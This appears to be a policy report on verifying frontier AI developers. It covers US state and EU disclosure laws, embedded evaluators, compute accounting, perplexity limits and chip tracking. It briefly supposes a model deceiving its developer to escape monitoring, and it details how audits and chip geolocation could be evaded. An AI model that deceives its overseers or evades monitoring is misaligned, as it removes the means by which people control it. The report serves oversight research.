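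Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires the report to include the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output formats, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report need not include any figures about training.

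New York's RAISE Act will require the same report in almost the same words, so a developer can use one document for both states. Its wording on frameworks is slightly stricter. Under SB 53, the framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. DIGIT, the New York office that keeps the register, may also consider further reporting requirements when it makes regulations, so it could require developers to report training compute without a new statute.

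### Incident reports

California gives frontier developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose engineers find strong evidence on 1 March that a model has evaded its monitoring, and confirm it on 5 March. New York's deadline would presumably fall on 4 March, before the confirmation. California's would fall on 16 or 20 March, depending on which day counts as the discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

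Both laws define critical safety incidents narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft as a critical safety incident before someone was hurt.

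In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives its signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach (including theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must instead produce a yearly public report of anonymised, aggregated information, and New York's equivalent starts a year later. The summaries of internal-use risks that large developers must submit in California, and to DIGIT in New York, are also confidential.

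### Trade secrets and false statements

Both state laws let a developer black out parts of the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. An investigator could then compare the two versions. Neither law requires the developer to publish a hash of the full version, which would let the investigator confirm that nobody had altered it since. In the EU, the regulator's file stays confidential under Article 53, and providers may withhold trade secrets from companies building on their models.

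SB 53 and the RAISE Act both prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The prohibition does not clearly cover a false figure for training compute, unless the figure is relevant to risk.

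Each violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. According to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, late amendments cut this maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and higher for later ones. Both laws apply these penalties only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would be bound by the rule against false statements but could not be fined under these clauses for breaking it.

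The AI Act allows much larger fines. A provider that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million.

### What disclosure has produced

The longest-running measurement of what developers publish shows a decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. Nine indicators cover compute, including the FLOP used in the final training run, the hardware and the energy. Seven companies reported on their own flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information (Stanford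 CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

Companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The five assessed members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Training data and training compute were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on upstream resources such as these. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

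Part of the fall from 58 is due to changes in the index. In 2025 the researchers replaced many of the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI to the companies they scored. Most companies assessed in both years also scored lower in 2025, Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37, but the change in indicators affects these comparisons too. AI21 Labs provides better evidence of a real decline in disclosure. In 2024 it disclosed its model's training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP) and energy use, but in 2025 it disclosed neither. It was still one of the three most transparent companies, with a score of 66.

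Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report published with the models in May 2025, is typical of such documents from leading developers. It covers one of the flagship models scored in the index. Most of its 120 or so pages describe safety tests. It lists broad categories of training data: public web pages up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, material from paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and synthetic data. It also says that Anthropic's web crawler obeys websites' instructions not to collect their pages, and it names the main post-training techniques. It omits the number of parameters, tokens and chips, the training compute, the length of the training run and the energy used. Without these figures, a reader could not estimate the models' training compute by either method. SB 53, which took effect later, would not have required Anthropic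 to disclose any of them.

Compliance with the EU's data template began poorly. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries and by 12 January 2026 had found only five, none from a major provider. The duty had applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market at that date have until August 2027. The researchers also built a scoring system with 242 measures to judge whether a summary is clear, complete and usable. The AI Office could not yet enforce the duty when they did this work, but in August 2026 it sent requests to more than 30 companies without summaries, which suggests that the problem persisted.

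Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of SB 53 in its first year.

### Empty reports and testable claims

Critics of disclosure rules argue that companies will publish whatever flatters them, or long documents with little in them. SB 53 allows this because, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI, found only partial or vague alignment, and questioned whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

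The transparency index partly supports this criticism. Companies usually publish test results, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer, so a company can report a true score that is misleading.

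The argument for disclosure is that others can hold a developer to what it has written. Before SB 53, a company could abandon its published safety framework with no legal penalty. Now a large frontier developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, and an auditor or employee can compare the framework with what the company did.

An early dispute involved OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, which the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had omitted safeguards its framework required at that level. *They Asked for Regulation*, a Controlplane Labs blog post critical of the industry, relayed the allegation. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Outsiders could make a specific accusation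 because the framework was published, but the framework's wording was loose enough for OpenAI to dispute the accusation.

Liability may encourage loose wording, because a vague promise is harder to break. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, recommends that Anthropic replace the qualitative thresholds in its framework with quantitative ones tied to risk. It also urges the company to restore the earlier commitments to pause development that it has weakened. SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its commitments as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects to break a promise can therefore withdraw it first, but must do so publicly.

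The liability argument is even weaker for rules on training, because the state laws attach penalties to statements about risk and the reports they require contain no training figures. An employee who knows that a published compute figure is false may also have less protection than a safety researcher. SB 53's whistleblower clauses cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who ran the training cluster might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

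## Auditing disclosures and accounting for computing

Auditors act on somebody else's behalf to examine the evidence behind a developer's statements. They read documents, question employees and test the model. None of this requires new technology, so governments and companies could begin in 2026 with the people and records they had. How much an audit can establish depends on what the developer must show and on who chose the auditor.

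### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to audit developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can query the model or examine source code, and it may appoint independent experts, paid with public money, to do the work.

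It can then order the developer to correct a breach, reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. A developer that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that gives false information. The first use of these powers, in late August 2026, was limited to requests for information.

Neither article mentions inspecting data centres. Officials could learn a great deal about a model's abilities by querying it, but not how many operations went into training it. They would still rely on the developer's records for that number.

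### Audits in American law

California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 goes further and provides for annual audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who may act as an auditor. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and offered developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. Developers could look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend on the state being willing to withdraw designations. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct.

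The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in Congress, would give the federal government some say over who audits AI developers. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

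### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator are each to check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors is to receive the reports.

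Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and method. The auditor must judge whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the portions of the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. None of the four promises concerns compute, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if the company had misreported its training compute.

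### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise two weeks earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic already published reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Brittney Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors, however, work for the state, and a bank cannot replace them.

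By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

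This is much more than METR had before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, drew on evidence that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's other evaluators still have narrower access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish, and an arrangement with Accenture's AI business is at an early stage.

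OpenAI promised to match Anthropic and later announced its own arrangement, which the blogger thezvi described in early December as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argued that neither company had delivered the full employee-like access it had promised, because both had intellectual property to hide.

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives some support to that complaint. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and described what was missing where it could. Readers still had to trust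 METR's judgement on evidence that METR said was open to several interpretations.

Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI also chooses its own reviewers, which experts quoted by CNA consider a threat to independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it should be able to survive if one company stopped cooperating, though it would lose its access to that company, as a regulator would not. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the whole plan, objects that Anthropic shares funders and personal ties with the AI safety organisations likely to supply evaluators.

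### Compute accounting

An embedded evaluator can confirm a developer's statement by checking the evidence behind it. Finding what the developer has left out requires a different procedure, called compute accounting. The auditor starts with all the computation the developer's chips could have performed and subtracts what the developer has declared.

The auditor first needs a list of all the chips the developer owns or rents, and proving that the list is complete is itself hard. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours in the audit period gives the available chip-hours. Logs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, show how many chips each job used and when the job started and stopped. The auditor groups the jobs into workloads, compares each group with other evidence, and calculates how many chip-hours remain unaccounted for.

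Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation over 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, they perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

An auditor who explained 95% of this computing would still leave about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That is as much computing as 5,000 chips would do in the whole quarter.

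The developer's 216 million chip-hours might divide as follows.

| Entry | Share | Chip-hours | What the auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a large model | 30% | 64.8 million | Checkpoints, training logs, parameters and tokens |
| Research experiments | 20% | 43.2 million | Code, job descriptions, interviews with staff |
| Serving customers | 40% | 86.4 million | Bills and counts of tokens |
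| Idle or under repair | 5% | 10.8 million | Electricity and maintenance records |
| Unexplained | 5% | 10.8 million | Nothing |

To keep the unexplained amount below 10^25 FLOP in one quarter, the auditor would have to account for 96.8% of the chip-hours. If 3% went unexplained in each of four quarters, every quarter would pass, but the total would be 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Because a developer can pause a run and resume it from a checkpoint in a later quarter, the auditor would need to carry the unexplained balance forward. The tolerance also shrinks as the number of chips grows, falling to about 0.3% for a single quarter with a million chips.

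Converting chip-hours into operations adds another uncertainty. The 40% is an average, and a secret run could be more efficient or use less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the missing 5% could contain over 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A careful violator would account for every chip-hour and hide a secret training run by overstating other uses. If serving customers took 35% of the chip-hours and the developer reported 40%, the difference could cover the secret run. An auditor can use bills to check how many tokens customers received. But the chip time needed for each token depends on the model, the length of the text and how many requests a chip handles at once, so the auditor might be unable to tell 35% from 40%. Idle time is easier to check because idle chips draw much less power.

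Pre-training can be even easier to check. Its 64.8 million chip-hours represent about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which should match the result of the six-operations formula. An evaluator can't make this comparison without knowing the architecture, which METR's team at Anthropic may not see.

Random checks can reduce the auditor's work. If the auditor draws 92 chip-hours at random and confirms that each went to its declared use, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 3.2% of all chip-hours were mislabelled. For a million chips and a tolerance of 0.3%, the auditor would need to check about 930 chip-hours. This assumes that the auditor can establish for certain what a chip was doing in a particular hour, which the developer's own logs cannot prove.

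### Verified disclosures of compute use

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project research group, recommends that frontier companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research and development (R&D), safety research and inference for customers. Third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland would like companies to publish the figures, but considers verification the essential part.

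Auditors would test correctness by checking that the computing visible to them was divided as claimed, and completeness by looking for computing hidden from them.

Lifland wrote in support of "pacing", or deliberately delaying the arrival of more capable AI. He claims, with "medium" confidence, that nearly every pacing proposal short of switching off the chips depends on these disclosures. He reasons that a company can evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is effectively monitoring. Even a rule that requires safeguards needs a consequence for companies that lack them, such as a halt to large training runs, and someone must verify the halt.

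Lifland also argues that delaying training runs would achieve little if research continued, because engineers would keep finding better algorithms and use them all when the run began. By the estimate quoted earlier, the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, so a six-month delay would make the eventual run about 1.7 times as effective. He therefore favours a cap on the share of compute that goes to AI R&D, which would slow the research itself.

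The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is more cautious about compulsory disclosure. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues say that companies are not required to disclose most information about the automation of AI research. They want companies to publish more of it voluntarily, but would legally require public disclosure only of how companies manage the risks.

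### Testing the claim on Amodei's proposals

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to start assessing risks before they trained a frontier model or used it internally. According to Hot Air's summary, government agencies or organisations they license would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Pacing the frontier would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

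Anthropic also announced two restrictions of its own. It delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or could audit the delay, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule.

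Lifland's claim fits these two restrictions to different degrees. To verify the delay from the present onward, an auditor needs to establish that no large pre-training run is under way on any of Anthropic's chips. Such a run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Its purpose is irrelevant, so the auditor needs a complete account of the chips but does not have to separate safety research from other research. The 14-day rule does require that separation, and an auditor would have to know which model each internal job used, who requested it and why.

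Much of the case for verified disclosures therefore depends on completeness, and Lifland's argument is strong on that point. His categories are necessary only for rules that treat some kinds of work differently from others, and they are the hardest part of a disclosure to audit.

Research and inference overlap because training uses inference and because engineers may ask a finished model to write training code. Lifland adds that a company could run its research through the service it offers customers, or rent a competitor's model for it. A category such as "external inference" identifies who sent a request, but the auditor would still have to find out what the sender did with the answer.

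The line between safety and capability is even less clear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide further training, began partly as safety research and became a standard way of making chatbots useful. Testing a model for dangerous abilities also involves learning how to elicit them. In the example above, a developer that assigned 10% of its chips to safety would have 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that category, and mislabelling a third of it would hide a run above the EU threshold.

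Auditors could avoid the second distinction by counting all research together, whatever its purpose. A cap would then also restrict safety research, defeating part of its aim. The Institute for Progress (IFP) defines pacing as moving resources away from the riskiest automated research towards safety work, resilience and wider use of existing AI. An auditor who cannot tell these activities apart could not show that resources had moved.

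### Perplexity as a measure of progress

A rule could avoid classifying research by limiting the model that comes out of it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measurement that might serve for this. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the perplexity of the company's base models, meaning models that have not yet gone through post-training. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text that was kept out of its training data:

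log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the 0.76 model's to a choice between 2.1.

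Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

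The measure has an advantage over training compute because it also captures better algorithms. A developer that found a way to reach 0.70 with a tenth of the usual compute would still hit the limit. But the measure would miss other routes to capability. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, greatly improves results without lowering the base model's perplexity. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later and was far more capable.

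Pachocki lists three other weaknesses of perplexity. It does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements may bring larger gains in ability. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because developers test on different text. OpenAI reported results on its internal code, which outsiders do not have. Microsoft nonetheless measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same dataset and obtained 0.819, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*.

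Even on the same text, a model's score depends on how it divides the text into tokens. A model whose tokens are 25% longer than those of the model that scored 0.76 makes fewer predictions, each harder. With the same overall ability, it would score 0.95 and appear worse than GPT-4. Dividing the total by the number of bytes of text instead of the number of tokens removes this distortion.

An auditor with access to a base model could measure its perplexity with little computing. Running 100 million tokens through a model with 400 billion active parameters takes about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, or under 50 hours on one H100 chip at 50% utilisation. But a developer near the limit wants a bad score, and could easily get one by adding noise to the model's output or handing over a checkpoint from earlier in training. The auditor would need evidence that the tested model was the one the developer used, and a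 full account of the developer's chips to rule out a better model kept elsewhere.

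## Finding and counting AI chips

Compute accounting starts from a list of chips, and any chip missing from that list is left out of every later step. Purchase records can supply most of the list for a single company. To list a whole country's chips, a verifier would have to combine the records of the firms that make, sell and house them, then check the list against the chips themselves.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. A chip can still be identified after its owner moves it to another building, and few companies can make one. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training spread over many small sites could escape rules that register only large clusters, so regulators need to track the chips as well.

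### The supply chain as a source of records

Each step in an advanced chip's life can leave a record. A lithography machine projects circuit patterns onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The factory cuts the wafer into processors, and a packaging plant joins each processor to stacks of fast memory. The finished chip then goes to a server maker or cloud company, is used in a data centre for some years, and is finally scrapped or sold second-hand.

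| Step | Record | What a verifier learns | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machine | Sales and servicing | Which factories can make advanced chips, and roughly how many wafers they can process | Older machines, which also make ordinary chips |
| Chip factory | Wafers processed, share of working chips | Number of processors made | Good chips reported as defective |
| Packaging | Processors and memory stacks used | A second count of finished chips | Parts diverted earlier |
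| Sale | Serial number, buyer, delivery address | The first owner | Resale and shell companies |
| Data centre | Installation and repair logs | Present location and operator | Chips in undeclared buildings |
| Disposal | Serial numbers of destroyed chips | When a chip leaves the count | Working chips written off as broken |

The early steps in making AI chips involve the fewest companies. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. But counting wafers gives only a rough estimate of the number of chips. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of Nvidia's H100, and some will be defective. If inspectors count 10,000 wafers but don't know whether 40 or 50 processors on each one work, their estimate will range from 400,000 to 500,000 chips.

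Packaging can help narrow that range. An H100 has five working memory stacks, so a plant that used 2 million stacks on this model should have produced about 400,000 chips. Other companies supply the memory, so to hide 100,000 chips, the plant would need them to falsify their delivery records too.

Inspectors can easily neglect disposal. If owners write off 2% of a world stock of 20 million chips each year and inspectors never see the remains, up to 400,000 working chips a year could leave the count. To prevent this, a verifier could require owners either to hand over dead chips or to destroy them in front of a witness who records the serial numbers.

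### Registers and inspections

A chip register would combine these records into one history for each chip. An entry might hold the serial number, model, owner, site and date of the last check, and the owner would have to report every sale or move. The most detailed recent proposal is Plan A, a scenario for a US–China agreement on AI that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two governments would tell designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and that both would send auditors to the factories. More modestly, IFP recommends that the US Bureau of Industry and Security keep track of sales of American chips.

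The register would need to list users as well as owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A register of owners alone would therefore list almost no chips under the names of two of the largest developers.

Chips sold before the register opened are harder to find and count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, discusses ways to locate them. In Scher and Thiergart's basic procedure, owners declare their chips, inspectors confirm the declaration, and cameras or devices on the chips then show that none has left.

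To check that the register's entries are true, inspectors have to draw serial numbers from it and look for those chips in the building. To find unregistered chips, they also have to pick racks at random and look up the installed chips in the register. An owner with two sites could show the same chips twice by moving them between visits, so inspectors should visit both sites on the same day or seal the racks they have counted. A printed serial number is easy to copy onto another chip, but an electronic identity that the chip proves with a secret key is harder to fake.

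*Summary*, a 2026 digest by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of Scher and Thiergart's report, says that inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology and compares them to visits under the START nuclear treaties. The obstacle is that a state must agree to let foreign inspectors into buildings where its companies keep their most valuable secrets. Inspectors also see only the buildings they are directed to.

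### Satellites, electricity and trade data

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes several other kinds of evidence that a state can collect about another without its consent, each with a precedent and a way to evade it. Commercial satellites can make out objects less than a metre across, which is enough to recognise large cooling units and track equipment deliveries. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections.

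Thermal images add evidence because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. On the earlier assumption of 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of servers and cooling, 300,000 chips would give off about 420 megawatts of heat, and 20,000 would give off about 28 megawatts. To hide the heat, an operator could put the hall underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. A smaller site could pass for an ordinary factory.

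Images show where a building is and how much it heats its surroundings, but not the number or model of the chips inside. Electricity records come closer, because a verifier who knows a site's consumption can estimate how many operations its chips could have performed, although newer chips perform more operations for the same power. According to the paper, such coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and an operator could hide the demand by building the data centre inside a power plant. Economists have similarly questioned China's growth figures when they rose faster than electricity use seemed to allow.

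Customs and bank records can reveal chips on their way to a site. If a region imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres need, a verifier has reason to ask where the rest went. US State Department officials already check buyers of American arms before and after shipment under the Blue Lantern programme. But chips made domestically leave no customs record, and shell companies can disguise a purchase.

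Employees may know what the records omit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. It paid $83 million to three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds. A determined state could stop its engineers from contacting a foreign verifier, so the paper suggests that an agreement include regular in-person interviews.

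Public information alone gives a very incomplete count of AI computing sites, even those whose owners are not hiding them. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity. A site missing from such a dataset would usually be an ordinary commercial one.

### Checking location by signal delay

A chip that can answer messages could help to show where it is. A reference server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the time taken. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

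maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a signal's round trip takes 10 milliseconds, it has 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so the chip must be within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure unless it knew the whole route was fibre, because radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

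A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. If several servers get quick replies, the chip must be in the area that lies within the maximum distance of every server. Forwarding the message to a chip elsewhere does not defeat the check, because the detour adds to the delay.

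Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal can have traveled at most about 1,500 km each way, so the chip cannot be in mainland China, but it could be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia. Ruling out the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, about 25 km from the server, would take a round trip of less than 0.2 milliseconds, and the chip might need longer than that to compute its signature. Signal delay is therefore useful for enforcing restrictions between distant countries but nearly useless for confirming that a chip is in a particular building. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in this imprecision because the owner may have to reveal only a general location.

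The method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer near the reference server, which would answer on time while the chip worked on another continent. MIRI cautions that current security measures are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. The verifier must also trust the servers, because a chip owner who controlled one could make it report a false delay or a false location for itself. The chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock, because the server's clock is enough to time the round trip.

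A chip that never replies may be broken, disconnected or stolen. If 1% of the chips in a register of 100,000 did not reply, inspectors would have 1,000 cases to resolve. Even a successful check does not show who is using the chip, because a developer in one country can rent chips in another over the internet.

### How many chips are already missing

Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips help show how much a verifier could miss. Researchers often convert different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. Five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of that stock, so a register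 could cover most existing capacity if these five firms cooperated.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, derives these totals mainly from vendors' revenue, reported prices and company disclosures, rather than by counting chips. In April 2026 it corrected an error in how it had handled Oracle's chips. The error had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is more than most estimates of how many chips have been smuggled.

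The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smuggling around those restrictions is the best-studied case of chip diversion. Epoch AI estimated in 2026, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 is about 3% of the world stock and a third of China's computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, which is close to the bottom of the range. Higher estimates depend on how much smuggling goes undetected. Public evidence covers about 45% of the trade if the median is correct, and less than a fifth if the top of the range is.

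The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It also extrapolated from known cases. It estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year.

China's total is also uncertain, partly because nobody knows how much capacity Chinese companies use remotely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two separate studies each estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but it describes the total as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. Epoch's figures imply a total nearer 2 million. The difference between these totals is larger than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggled chips, though some of it may reflect different dates and definitions.

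Smuggling estimates show how easily chips can be smuggled past one country's export controls, but they do not measure how many chips a state would hide from treaty verifiers. A chip that entered China in violation of US law may sit in a large commercial data centre that the Chinese government knows about and could declare. The government could also hide chips made legally in Chinese factories.

### What hidden chips could train

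According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects investigators to trace all but 1.5% of existing chips. In its most favourable case, the low end of an 80% interval, 0.1% of the world's compute would go unmonitored. The project reasons that most chips are in data centres that are too large and use too much power to hide, and that the records of Nvidia, TSMC and others would lead investigators to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, similarly put about 99% of AI compute in large data centres that states could declare, but their figure does not independently confirm the project's estimate.

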